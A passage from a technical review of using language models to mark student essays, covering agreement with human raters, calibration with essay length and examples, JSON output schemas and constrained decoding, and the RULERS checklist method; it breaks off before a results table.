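In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found the same faults in other models and suggest a reason for them. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and three generations of Llama the essay question, the rubric and the mark range. The essays came from two questions in the older ASAP collection and from DREsS. QWK with the human marks was at most 0.34, while two human raters reached 0.72 on the ASAP essays. The models marked weak essays too high and strong ones too low, and the size of the error varied roughly linearly with the human mark.

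Mathew and colleagues then read essays on which a model and a human differed widely. Many of the essays that humans scored low were easy to read but short, with little support for their claims, and the models gave them credit for addressing the question. Every essay with the top human mark contained errors that a grammar checker could detect, mostly in spelling. The human raters had let these pass, while the models often pointed them out and marked the essays lower. Mathew and colleagues suggest that humans tolerate small errors when an argument is well developed, but say that the existing essay collections can't test this.

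Some of these models had more trouble matching the scale of the human marks than the models in Rangel and Davalos did. On one ASAP question, Llama 3's marks had a correlation of 0.57 with the human marks but a QWK of only 0.30, so correcting their level and spread could nearly double the QWK.

Differences between the human markers could explain why these results seem to conflict with the Cambridge-led trial, where OpRaise reported that models gave too much credit for length. On the American school essays, human marks followed length closely and the models' marks followed it moderately. On the university essays, OpRaise found a small link between length and the models' marks and almost none for the human marks. A model with the same mild preference for longer essays would therefore look too sensitive to length compared with the university markers and not sensitive enough compared with the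 school markers.

The human markers may have differed because length is a better sign of quality in sixth-graders' essays than in university students' essays. A sixth-grader who writes 150 words has often not developed an argument, whereas nearly every university student writes enough to do so. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because the trial's later analysis did not confirm that the models reward length more than human markers do.

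### Calibration with human-marked essays

Rangel and Davalos tested whether a small set of human-marked essays could bring the models' marks into line. They drew between 25 and 400 essays at random from the 1,000, used them for calibration and measured QWK on the rest, repeating this 40 times for each size. The method with the best results combines the marks of three models with the length of the essay:

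1. Pick the three models with the highest QWK on the calibration essays and average their marks.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the human mark from this average and the natural logarithm of the word count.
3. Choose five cut-points that divide the resulting score into six marks. Each mark at first gets the same share of the calibration essays as human raters gave it, and the cut-points then move one at a time to wherever QWK is highest.
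4. Apply the formula and the cut-points to the remaining essays.

In one run with 100 calibration essays, the formula was

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model mark) + 1.39 × ln(word count)

with cut-points at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. One essay had 610 words, and all three models gave it a 3. The formula gives −6.91 + 1.71 + 8.91 = 3.71. (Rangel and Davalos report 3.68, a difference that rounding in the published coefficients can explain.) This is above three cut-points and below the fourth, so the essay's mark rises from 3 to 4. The human mark was 5.

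The table shows the average QWK on essays outside the calibration set.

| Method | 25 calibration essays | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncalibrated | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
| Three best models with cut-points | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Length alone with cut-points | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Three best models and length | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

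(The first row changes because the calibration essays also decide which model counts as the best.)

Cut-points made the best single model worse unless there were 400 calibration essays. When a model gives only whole marks, mostly 2, 3 and 4, there is almost nothing for cut-points to adjust. Stretching those few marks over the whole scale produces more 1s and 5s, but many go to the wrong essays. With 100 calibration essays, the share of marks that were wrong by at least two points rose from 7% to 20%.

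Averaging three models' marks before calibration gives finer steps and brings QWK to 0.621, still well short of 0.745, as the estimate from the correlation suggested. The large gain comes from adding the word count, which is new information about the essay rather than a better use of the model's marks. With the word count, the system gave a 5 or 6 to 71% of the essays that human raters had scored 5 or 6, compared with 9% for the best uncalibrated model. Only 3% of the system's marks were off by two or more points.

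Length alone, at 0.688, also beat every open-weight model and came close to the 0.70 threshold. The models' judgement adds 0.07 to that figure. Small models do even worse against a length baseline. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, September 2026) tested four models with at most three billion parameters on the older ASAP essays, using a consumer graphics card. The best reached a QWK of 0.388, while rescaling essay length to the range of marks reached 0.523.

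### Why word count makes a bad criterion

Under the formula, a student who doubled the length of an essay would add 1.39 × ln 2, or 0.96, to its score, while one extra mark from each of the three models would add only 0.57 in total. The table uses the published coefficients to calculate the final mark for essays of different lengths.

| Average model mark | Final mark 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
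| 3 | under 160 words | 160–260 | 260–500 | 500–790 | 790–1,570 | over 1,570 |
| 4 | under 100 words | 100–170 | 170–330 | 330–530 | 530–1,040 | over 1,040 |

If all three models give a 300-word essay a 4, its final mark is 3, and if they give a 550-word essay a 3, its final mark is 4. A student who knew this could raise their mark by padding the essay.

Rangel and Davalos accept the objection. They treat the length baseline as a check on the figures and advise against using length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions. They recommend that researchers publish a calibrated length baseline beside their QWK to show how much of the agreement comes from more than word count. Their practical advice is harder to reconcile with this, since they also describe how a school could fit the combination of model marks and length on a few dozen of its own essays, with humans reviewing very high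 and very low marks. That might be acceptable for low-stakes practice essays, but a student could still get a wrong mark in the middle of the scale because of word count, and no human would review it.

A high QWK also shows only that a grader's marks agree with those of the human raters, not that it judges essays well, because the raters may have habits that the rubric does not support. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) compares human marks on the older ASAP essays with marks from ChatGPT and Llama. Longer essays with more connecting words tended to get higher human marks regardless of spelling and grammar mistakes, even though the rubrics cover such mistakes. The two models' marks did reflect the mistakes, which moved them further from the human marks. Rangel and Davalos suggest that a model that gives length less weight may follow the rubric more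 faithfully than the raters do.

But the human raters may not have been rewarding length itself. Longer essays often have more reasons and evidence, which the rubric does reward. We can't tell from a correlation with length whether a rater values development or is impressed by sheer volume. One way to test this is to have trained raters mark pairs of essays that make the same points at different lengths.

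It is also unclear how well the calibration would transfer to a new assignment. When Rangel and Davalos tested the method on each of seven essay questions after fitting it on the other six, QWK averaged 0.74 and was at least 0.70 on five of them. But each test used more than 700 human-marked essays for calibration, far more than the few dozen they recommend to schools. On "Car-free cities", which had the longest essays, the method reached only 0.63, while the best model without calibration reached 0.70. Students wrote more for the same mark on that question, so a formula fitted on the others gave them too much credit for length.

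### Example essays as anchors

Teachers can also put marked essays in the prompt as examples, whose text carries much more information than their word counts.

In *Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4* (2023), Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues at the language-learning company Duolingo had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate essays that English learners wrote in five minutes. The models placed each essay at one of six levels of language ability or in one of two categories for unscorable answers. Without examples, neither model beat a simple program that used only the character count, and both put most essays at the two middle levels. With one example for each of the eight categories, GPT-4 reached a QWK of 0.81 and used the whole scale. Duolingo's own scoring software, trained on hundreds of thousands of essays, reached 0.84, and two human raters reached 0.87.

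More examples brought no significant gain. A detailed rubric and a request for reasons helped GPT-4 considerably when it had no examples, but hardly at all once it had one example for each group. In that experiment, a description of each level and an example of each level seem to have given the model much the same information.

Newer models also benefit from example essays, though less. Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, had GPT-5.1 mark 450 essays from ASAP 2.0 with the full rubric. Adding two example essays for each mark, 12 in all, raised its QWK from 0.566 to 0.717. The share of exact matches rose only from 49% to 54%, so the examples probably raised QWK mainly by reducing the larger errors.

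The gains came mostly in the upper half of the scale. With the examples, GPT-5.1 matched the human mark on 63 of the 103 essays marked 4, up from 44, and on eight of the 26 marked 5, up from two. It often gave the other 18 essays marked 5 a 3 or a 4. On essays marked 3, it did slightly worse with the examples than without them.

Mathew and colleagues used only two examples in total and got uneven results, which they call modest. QWK still rose in 17 of their 18 combinations of model and essay collection, by between 0.02 and 0.27. Telling the models which grade the student was in helped much less, changing QWK by 0.06 or less apart from one large gain for Llama 2. Kucia and colleagues had suggested that models mark grammar harshly because their prompts leave out the writer's age and background, but this result gives little reason to expect that adding age alone would help much.

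The main obstacle for a teacher who wants to use examples is finding them. Only ten of the 1,000 essays in Rangel and Davalos's sample had a human mark of 6, so a school with similar students would have to read about 200 essays to find two. A random calibration set of 25 essays would contain about two with a mark of 5 or 6, and most sets would contain no 6.

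## JSON output schemas: what a fixed format guarantees and what it leaves open

A fixed format lets software read a model's marks, which is difficult when the model replies in free text. Gu and colleagues give the example of a model that replies "low relevance" when the prompt asks for a number. The 22 models that Rangel and Davalos compared all had to reply in the same format, but their marks still differed widely. Across pairs of the 18 open-weight models, the median QWK was 0.529 and the lowest was 0.209.

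In JSON Schema, the standard notation for output schemas, Rangel and Davalos's two-field format looks like this:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "score": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 6},
   "rationale": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["score"]}
```

Each part rules out a different kind of unusable reply.

| Part of the schema | Rules out | Still allows |
|---|---|---|
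| An object with named fields | Three paragraphs of advice with a number inside | Extra fields, such as a second score |
| "score" is required | A rationale with no mark | A mark with no rationale |
| The score is an integer | 4.5, "B+", "a strong 4" | Any whole number |
| Minimum 1, maximum 6 | 0, 7 or 85 | Any wrong mark from 1 to 6 |
| The rationale is a string | A list or a number in place of text | Empty text, or reasons that contradict the mark |

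*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a schema for rating text from 1 to 5 that requires the rating and bans extra fields. Analytic rubrics also need a required field for each criterion, because otherwise a model can skip a criterion and still return a valid answer. *Alice* (2026), a German benchmark for marking short answers, therefore prompts the model to include every element of the rubric exactly once. It also prompts the model to use the names of the rubric's levels instead of numbers, so that the model can't give a mark from some other scale by mistake.

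### Constrained decoding, token by token

Constrained decoding enforces a schema one token at a time. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. As *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) explains, a program called Outlines first turns the schema into a finite state machine, a map of the positions a valid answer can reach and the tokens that can follow each one. At each step, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. In a study from Télécom Paris and Nokia Bell Labs, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this step as a formula, which in simplified form is

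new probability = old probability / Z for an allowed token, and 0 for a forbidden one

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

In this example, the model is grading the cowboy essay, which has a human mark of 4. It has written `{"score": ` and is about to give the mark. The probabilities below are invented, and Z is 0.80.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
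| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| A quotation mark, to begin "B+" | 0.12 | 0 |
| 75, as a percentage | 0.08 | 0 |

If the model gives a score of 3, the schema allows it to move to the next field or end the answer, but not to write 3.5 or 35. The schema allows almost any text in the rationale.

Masking raises the probability of the human mark from 0.30 to 0.375. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking never makes the correct answer less likely, provided that answer fits the schema and neither the prompt nor any earlier reasoning changes. But the probability of a 3 rises by the same factor, 1.25, so a model that always takes its most probable token gives the essay a 3 with or without the schema.

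Masking can hide a mistake. Suppose a model misreads the scale as 1 to 10 and starts to write 10. If its vocabulary splits 10 into the tokens 1 and 0, the schema allows the 1 and blocks the 0, so the intended highest mark is recorded as the lowest. Without the constraint, a program could have caught the 10 as out of range.

### Asking for JSON without enforcing it

Many graders only ask for JSON in the prompt. A program called a parser then looks for the mark in the reply, and the grader can resend the request if the parser finds none. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested four output formats on 37 models acting as judges of other models' replies. Each judge had to explain itself and give a verdict such as harmful or not harmful. The test used 15 items and checked only the format, not whether the verdict was right.

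Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put the verdict in double brackets and included a JSON object somewhere in the reply. Only a few consistently returned JSON and nothing else, and the instruction to put the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results. A parser should therefore search the reply for a JSON object instead of assuming the whole reply is JSON.

Biskupski and Kleber kept only the 30 of 37 models that produced valid JSON in at least 90% of replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and added stray spaces, but they did not want to exclude such a strong model so early, so they made their parser more tolerant for it. Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

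The choice of parser can change a result substantially. In *Say What You Mean*, published by the structured-output company .txt in November 2024, Kurt parsed the same recorded Llama 3 8B replies to a word puzzle in three ways. A strict search pattern found the right answer in 35% of them, a second language model in 57% and a more flexible set of patterns in 61%.

A tolerant parser can also return a mark the model never gave. Rangel and Davalos's parser first tried to read the whole reply as JSON, then looked for a JSON object inside other text, then for the "score" key and finally for a digit on its own. That last step would correctly read "I would give this a 4", but it could also take a 3 from "the writer gives 3 reasons", so asking the model again is safer.

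Rangel and Davalos left out essays for which the parser found no mark, and reported how many there were. This hardly mattered for 17 of the 18 open-weight models, which gave a valid mark for at least 98% of the essays. Qwen3.5-397B did so for only 22%, so its QWK of 0.427 is based on about 220 essays. If it failed more often on certain kinds of essay, such as long ones, this QWK doesn't describe its marking of the whole sample. Rangel and Davalos enforced the schema only where the software running the model supported it. The low rate suggests that the schema wasn't enforced for this model or that its replies broke off before the mark.

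The structured output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only a subset of JSON Schema, according to *ExtractBench* (2026). The interface that Rangel and Davalos used for Anthropic's models did not support numeric bounds, so their program had to reject marks outside 1 to 6 afterwards. Where an interface ignores bounds but accepts a list of allowed values, listing the marks from 1 to 6 has the same effect. In *ExtractBench*'s tests, a schema with 369 fields never produced a valid result, but a schema for marking essays is far smaller.

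### A valid answer that is three marks off

This invented reply to the cowboy essay satisfies every part of the schema:

```
{"score": 1,
 "rationale": "The essay is disorganised, and errors such as 'defineatly' and 'World War 11' obscure its meaning."}
```

The mark of 1 is a whole number in the right range, and the rationale quotes real errors and echoes the rubric's description of a 1. But the human mark was 4, and QWK penalises a gap of three marks nine times as heavily as a gap of one. The reply would still be valid if the rationale praised the essay, because the schema doesn't compare the mark with the rationale. A stricter schema can require quotations from the essay, as the RULERS system does, but a genuine quotation can still accompany a wrong mark. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema".

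*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measures the form and the content of JSON answers separately. All 21 models passed the check on form more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. The benchmark also tested three models on a smaller set of 115 items with the vendor enforcing the schema. For the two Gemini models, the pass rate on form rose by about ten percentage points and value accuracy by two or three. For GPT-5.4, the pass rate fell by six points and value accuracy barely changed.

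A grader is consistent in form if every reply has the same readable fields. It is consistent in judgement if it gives the same essay the same mark each time and equally good essays equal marks. A school that gets 1,000 valid marks for 1,000 essays knows only that the form was consistent. In *GIM*, a reasoning benchmark from Meta, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five models judge the same answers, all with structured output. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.919, but the judges differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points.

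### Does structured output reduce bias?

Patel and colleagues also write that structured-output constraints reduce verbosity bias, the tendency to rate longer answers higher, and position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, such as first in a pair. In their main text, they support this with two citations from 2023 but do not compare judges with and without a schema.

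The cited papers establish that the biases exist, but they don't show that a schema reduces them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng and colleagues, addresses position bias by judging each pair of answers once in each order. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, by Wang and colleagues, averages the scores from both orders and has the model write its evidence before scoring. A schema can put the evidence first, but using JSON doesn't ensure that order.

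Two other features of GIM's design probably do more than its output format to limit the effects of answer order and length. Its judges assess one answer at a time, so they have no pair whose order could matter. They also check each criterion separately, so a long answer gets no credit for a criterion it doesn't meet. In Rangel and Davalos's comparison, the correlation between essay length and a model's marks ranged from 0.24 to 0.51 with the same schema throughout, so the format did not determine how much length counted.

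### Score first or rationale first

A model writes its answer from left to right, and each token can depend only on the text before it. Rangel and Davalos's schema lists the score before the rationale. A model that follows this order chooses the score before writing any explanation, so the rationale can only justify a score already chosen. In the essay prompt from *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, the model first describes the evidence it found, then explains why that evidence fits the chosen level better than the next one, and gives the score last.

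Field order should matter less for a model that reasons before it answers, because the reasoning can then inform the mark. But reasoning first does not guarantee better marks. Gemma-4-31B, whose replies were too short for much reasoning, agreed more closely with the human raters than Kimi-K2.6 did, though Kimi-K2.6 wrote about 30 times as much.

Models don't always write the fields in the intended order. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on a word puzzle in JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but not a particular schema. The model put its answer before its reason in every reply, so it never worked through the problem first.

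Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a JSON response should put the score or the reasons first. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), models rated dialogues in both orders. The order changed the spread of some models' scores, even when their reasons were similar. The study favours putting reasons first because this produced more comprehensive evaluations, but those evaluations may not be closer to human judgement.

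Two studies found that models scored text worse when they gave their reasons before the score. In *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (2023), ChatGPT's ratings became slightly less accurate. Its reasons were similar and mostly negative whatever the text, and the scores that followed were lower and closer together. An essay grader that did the same would give marks in a narrower range. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model that rated short texts from 0 to 2 agreed better with human annotators when it gave the score before the explanation. That order also cut the output needed for each rating from about 150 tokens to ten.

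*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) found that requiring a reasoning field before the answer raised accuracy on a classification task by 15 to 24 percentage points in all five model set-ups reported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 82% to 99% even with its built-in reasoning switched on. But Lin compared a reasoning field with no reasoning field, so the gain may come from the extra reasoning and not from its position alone.

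None of these experiments used student essays. Writing out the reasons may help when a model has to apply unfamiliar definitions, as in Lin's task, and hurt when its reasons are the same for every text. It could help or hurt when a model marks with a six-level rubric. A school could test this by having a model mark the same human-marked essays with two schemas that differ only in field order. Even if both schemas agree equally well with the human marks, a teacher shouldn't treat a rationale written after the mark as an account of how the model reached it.

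### Can a fixed format make answers worse?

Tam and colleagues are best known for the broader finding that format restrictions weaken a model's reasoning. They tested six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. On mathematics and symbol puzzles, JSON mode did worst in most cases and plain text usually did best. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers. Essay marking partly resembles both kinds of task, since the mark is one of six categories but choosing it may take several steps of reasoning.

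Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 87% when the prompt asked only for JSON to 23% when it also specified the fields. Unreadable replies may explain much of this drop, since parsing failed for 60% of the model's JSON replies on that task. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 89%.

Kurt replied that poor prompts had caused the decline. On the word puzzle, which asks for the last letters of four names, the JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" but did not mention JSON, the fields or which tool to use. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran three tasks with Llama 3 8B. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated the test and added GPT-4o-mini.

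| Task | Llama 3 8B (Kurt): not enforced → enforced | GPT-4o-mini (Castillo): plain text → enforced schema |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77% → 78% | 94% → 93% |
| Last letters of names | 73% → 77% | 87% → 87% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% → 44% | 95% → 90% |

Kurt's company has a commercial interest in structured output, but Castillo got similar results for Llama 3 8B. On two of the tasks, Kurt's unenforced prompts also asked for JSON, so he mostly measured the effect of enforcing the format, not of using JSON. Kurt's criticism of the prompts was right, but GPT-4o-mini still did worse with a schema on the shuffled objects task. When Castillo added three worked examples to the prompt, the gap widened to 93% without the schema and 66% with it.

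Tests from 2026 still give mixed results on how enforcing an output format in software affects performance. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the requested format the same and changed only whether software enforced the format. Ten open-weight models did as well or better with enforcement. Limiting the possible answers, for instance to four letters, helped more consistently than fixing the JSON structure, with gains of up to 17.4%. An essay schema limits answers in the same way when it restricts scores to a range of 1 to 6. But in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, while asking for JSON without enforcing it made little difference. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcement raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but cut Hermes-4-405B's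 first-attempt accuracy from 92.5% to 35.0%.

Part of the disagreement may come from how much a model can reason before the constraint begins. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues assumes that enforcement leaves the reasoning unchanged. If software enforces the schema from the first token, a model that would have worked through the problem in plain text has to answer at once or fit its reasoning into a field. The software can instead let the model reason freely and enforce the schema only for the final answer. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, this added fewer than 15 tokens, whereas a second request to convert the answer to JSON nearly doubled the token count.

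### Instructions hidden in the schema

Each field in a schema can have a description, a line of text explaining what the field should contain. The model reads these descriptions, though developers often treat them as documentation. Lin tested how much they influence the answer by having a model sort 48 short workplace messages into four types according to how they present a conclusion and a reason. For example, "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load" gives the conclusion first. The types had made-up names such as "tomil" and "varek", so a model without the definitions could only guess and would be right about 25% of the time.

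Lin put the definitions in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a request), in the schema description, or in both, with the schema's definitions deliberately swapped so that they were wrong. These are the accuracies with the models' built-in reasoning off:

| Model | Correct definitions in prompt | Correct definitions in schema | Correct in prompt, wrong in schema |
|---|---|---|---|
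| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 77% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 80% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 83% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored far below the guessing rate when the definitions conflicted, so it must have been following the wrong ones much of the time. GPT-5.5 scored perfectly with the definitions in either place but lost 27 points when the two sets disagreed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 gave the schema less weight, so wrong descriptions affected them less, but they were also less accurate when the schema held the only definitions.

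Lin's test used only 48 messages, and its contradictions were as strong as possible. A real grading system is more likely to have a small mismatch. For example, a school might revise the rubric in its prompt and forget that the description of the "score" field still defines a 3 as "meets the standard". Some models would probably follow the old definition for some essays, and every mark would still be valid under the schema. Lin recommends keeping each definition in one master copy and testing a model with one consistent and one contradictory version, which takes fewer than 100 requests.

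Schema text also matters in experiments on marking without a rubric. If the prompt contains no criteria but the schema has fields called "organisation" and "evidence", the field names still indicate which qualities to judge. Results from Kucia and colleagues suggest that naming the qualities may provide much of a rubric's benefit, so researchers who report a no-rubric result should publish the schema along with the prompt.

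## RULERS: turning a rubric into a fixed checklist with quoted evidence

An output schema fixes the fields of an answer, but the model still has to interpret the rubric afresh for every essay. Hong and colleagues marked the cowboy essay criterion by criterion with RULERS, a system that also fixes how the model applies the rubric and how its answers become a mark. They posted the first version of their paper in January 2026 under the title *RULERS*, then revised and renamed it. RULERS uses prompts, a program that checks the replies, and a small statistical model fitted afterwards, without retraining the language model.

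Hong and colleagues built RULERS to deal with three faults, and each stage deals with one of them. "Rubric execution drift" means that a model reads the same rubric differently when the wording, the order of the criteria or the output format changes. "Unverifiable score attribution" means that a mark comes with a fluent explanation that nobody can check against the essay. "Human-scale misalignment" means that marks are too harsh, too generous or too close together compared with human marks.

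### Writing the checklist once

Before any marking starts, a language model converts the official rubric into a JSON file. For ASAP 2.0, the file contains four criteria (position, evidence, organisation and language), descriptions of what the marks mean for each, and 20 checklist items. The official rubric is holistic, so the split into four is the researchers' own. Every item also specifies what kind of evidence the model must supply. These are seven of the items, with the decisions for the cowboy essay:

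| Item | Criterion | Evidence required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear position | Position | A quoted sentence | 2 |
| Uses relevant evidence from the source | Evidence | A quoted sentence | 2 |
| Explains how the evidence supports the position | Evidence | A passage from one paragraph | 1 |
| Orders reasons in a coherent progression | Organisation | A passage from one paragraph | 1 |
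| Keeps a focused flow overall | Organisation | A short diagnosis with supporting quotes | 1 |
| Controls grammar, spelling and mechanics | Language | A quoted sentence | 1 |
| Is readable enough for the task | Language | None, but the model lowers its confidence or flags the essay for a human | 1 |

The program then computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and reuses the same file for every essay. The hash confirms that every essay was marked against the same wording, but the model still has to decide each time whether a progression is "coherent". According to the code repository, LabRAI's *Rulers*, any change in the model's interpretation would alter the hash, but this is true only while the model is writing the checklist.

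The checklist that a rubric produces also depends partly on chance. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o write each checklist three times. For ASAP 2.0 it produced 20 items under the same four criteria every time, and only one item across the three runs had no basis in the rubric. But the kinds of evidence the items required varied, especially for SummHF, a collection of human-rated summaries, where the number of items that needed a quoted sentence averaged 11.7 with a standard deviation of 7.2. Two schools that each generated and locked a checklist from the same rubric could therefore mark against different items.

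### Decisions of 0, 1 or 2, with quotes

To mark an essay, the program numbers its sentences and paragraphs and sends them to the model with the locked file. The model rates every item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). For each criterion, it must also give at least two quotes and a short reason why the mark is not one level higher or lower. The prompt includes a warning against giving all criteria the same mark without good reason.

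The program, not the model, turns the decisions into a mark for each criterion. It adds them up, divides by the highest possible total and stretches the result over the scale:

criterion mark = lowest mark + (sum of decisions / (2 × number of items)) × (highest mark − lowest mark)

Suppose a criterion has four items and the model rates them 2, 1, 2 and 0. The sum is 5 out of a possible 8, or 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6 this becomes 1 + 0.625 × 5 = 4.125, which rounds to 4.

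This arithmetic is easy to audit, but it can give quite different essays the same mark, and it makes the top and bottom marks hard to reach. Ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 2 also add up to 5 and give a 4, although that essay has a little of every quality and the other essay lacks one altogether. With four items, only a perfect 8 earns a 6, because a total of 7 gives 5.375, which rounds to 5. Only an essay that fails every item gets a 1, because a total of 1 gives 1.625, which rounds to 2. This is stricter than a rubric that allows a few errors in a 6, and it probably adds to score compression before calibration.

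The evidence check compares each quote with the sentence or paragraph that the model cited. All eight pieces of evidence for the cowboy essay passed. The check catches invented quotes, which is useful to a teacher who has to explain a mark to a student, but it doesn't test whether a quote supports the decision. For the item on ordering reasons, the model cited the sentence in which the student says people should join "for a few different reasons". The quote passed, although it shows nothing about the order of those reasons. The check can also verify little when the model gives a 0 for a missing explanation, because there is no text to quote.

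Hong and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching can reject a genuine quote because of a formatting difference, and that the system may then cap the mark. Misspelt essays may be at greater risk. If a model silently corrected "oppurtunity" while copying the cowboy essay's last line, the quote would no longer match.

### Fitting the result to human marks

The last stage uses 200 human-marked texts. For each one, the program collects the criterion marks and a few other signals. The cowboy essay's marks are 4 for position, 4 for evidence, 3 for organisation and 3 for language. Its other signals are the logarithm of its length (7.74, from a length of 2,307, evidently in characters), the model's confidence (0.85), the model's uncertainty (0.15) and an indicator for ties (0).

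A ridge regression predicts the human mark from these signals, their squares and their products. It penalises large weights, which matters because eight signals produce 44 terms and there are only 200 essays to fit them on. The program then converts the prediction to a mark by its rank among the predictions for the calibration essays. If those essays had the same mix of marks as Rangel and Davalos's sample of 1,000, 72% would have a 3 or lower and 93% a 4 or lower, so a new essay whose prediction was higher than 80% of theirs would get a 4. The boundary for a 6 would depend on only about two of the 200 essays.

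For the cowboy essay, this stage turned a plain average of 3.5 into 4, the human mark. (Hong and colleagues chose the essay as an illustration, so it is no evidence of how often this happens.)

The RULERS paper also presents the similar spread of RULERS's marks and human marks as a sign that the system follows human standards. But matching by rank produces much of that similarity automatically. A program that assigned marks at random, in the same proportions as the human graders, would match the human spread just as well and have a QWK of about 0.

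### The four rival designs

Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other ways of using a rubric. The simplest is direct scoring, in which the model receives the raw rubric in its prompt and gives one mark. The other three divide the grading into parts.

Lee, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring*, marked each criterion in a separate conversation. ChatGPT first condensed the human rubric into four criteria, each with its own scale from 0 to 10. For each criterion, the marking model found relevant quotes, commented on them, and gave a mark. The program averaged the four marks, pulled in extreme values, and stretched the averages over the official scale, so that the lowest in the batch became the lowest possible mark and the highest became the highest possible mark. If the averages in a batch ran from 4 to 8, an essay with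 a 7 would get 1 + (7 − 4) × 5/4 = 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 6, which rounds to 5. This method needs no human marks, but it assumes that every batch covers the full scale, so if the best essay in a class deserved a 4, it would still get a 6.

On the older ASAP essays, Llama 2 13B, a weak open-weight model from 2023, reached a QWK of 0.205 when it gave one overall mark. Marking all four criteria in one reply raised this to 0.306, marking them in separate conversations raised it to 0.492, and finding quotes first raised it to 0.560. Some of the first gain came from the stretching, since an overall mark with stretching reached 0.303. For ChatGPT on the same essays, the full method reached 0.430, less than the 0.455 from one overall mark with stretching. Separate marking did help ChatGPT on TOEFL11, by 0.06 over a stretched overall mark.

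*AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, comes from the University of Georgia group that ran the Mixtral study of science answers. It uses one prompt to extract from the answer what the rubric asks for and another to give the mark. In the paper's example, students say which plastic stretches most and suggest improvements to an experiment. A valid conclusion earns 3 with two improvements and 2 with one. The extraction step fills in a JSON form with the conclusion, lists of improvements and a count. The scoring step receives the form, the answer and the rubric.

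The example also shows how an extraction error could affect the mark. The student proposes two changes, stating what kind of plastic each sample is and how much weight hangs on each clamp. The form lists only the weight, and the mark is 2. Unless there was a good reason to reject the other suggestion, the student lost a mark in the extraction step. In a check against human annotation of 258 science answers, the model correctly counted the improvements to the experiment's design in 72%.

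*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) breaks the criteria into yes/no questions and uses the share of "yes" answers as the score, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. The researchers wrote a first set of questions by hand, then had GPT-4o add variations and remove unsuitable ones. They tested the method on summaries and dialogue with 12 models. Its clearest benefit was that the models agreed with each other more than they did under a method that rates text on a numbered scale. Fleiss's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, rose from 0.19 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.34 to 0.45 on dialogue. The researchers warn that yes/no answers suit longer texts less well, because the first half may be clear and the second half confused. Most student essays are longer than the texts they tested. In RULERS, the model can record such a case with the middle rating of 1.

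Checklists have become popular, and *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software library, collects ten published checklist methods. But *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve automatic evaluation, and that items that made it worse often resembled human-written ones.

### Results on ASAP 2.0

Hong and colleagues marked 7,421 test essays with each method. The table gives the QWK with the human marks. Only RULERS uses calibration here.

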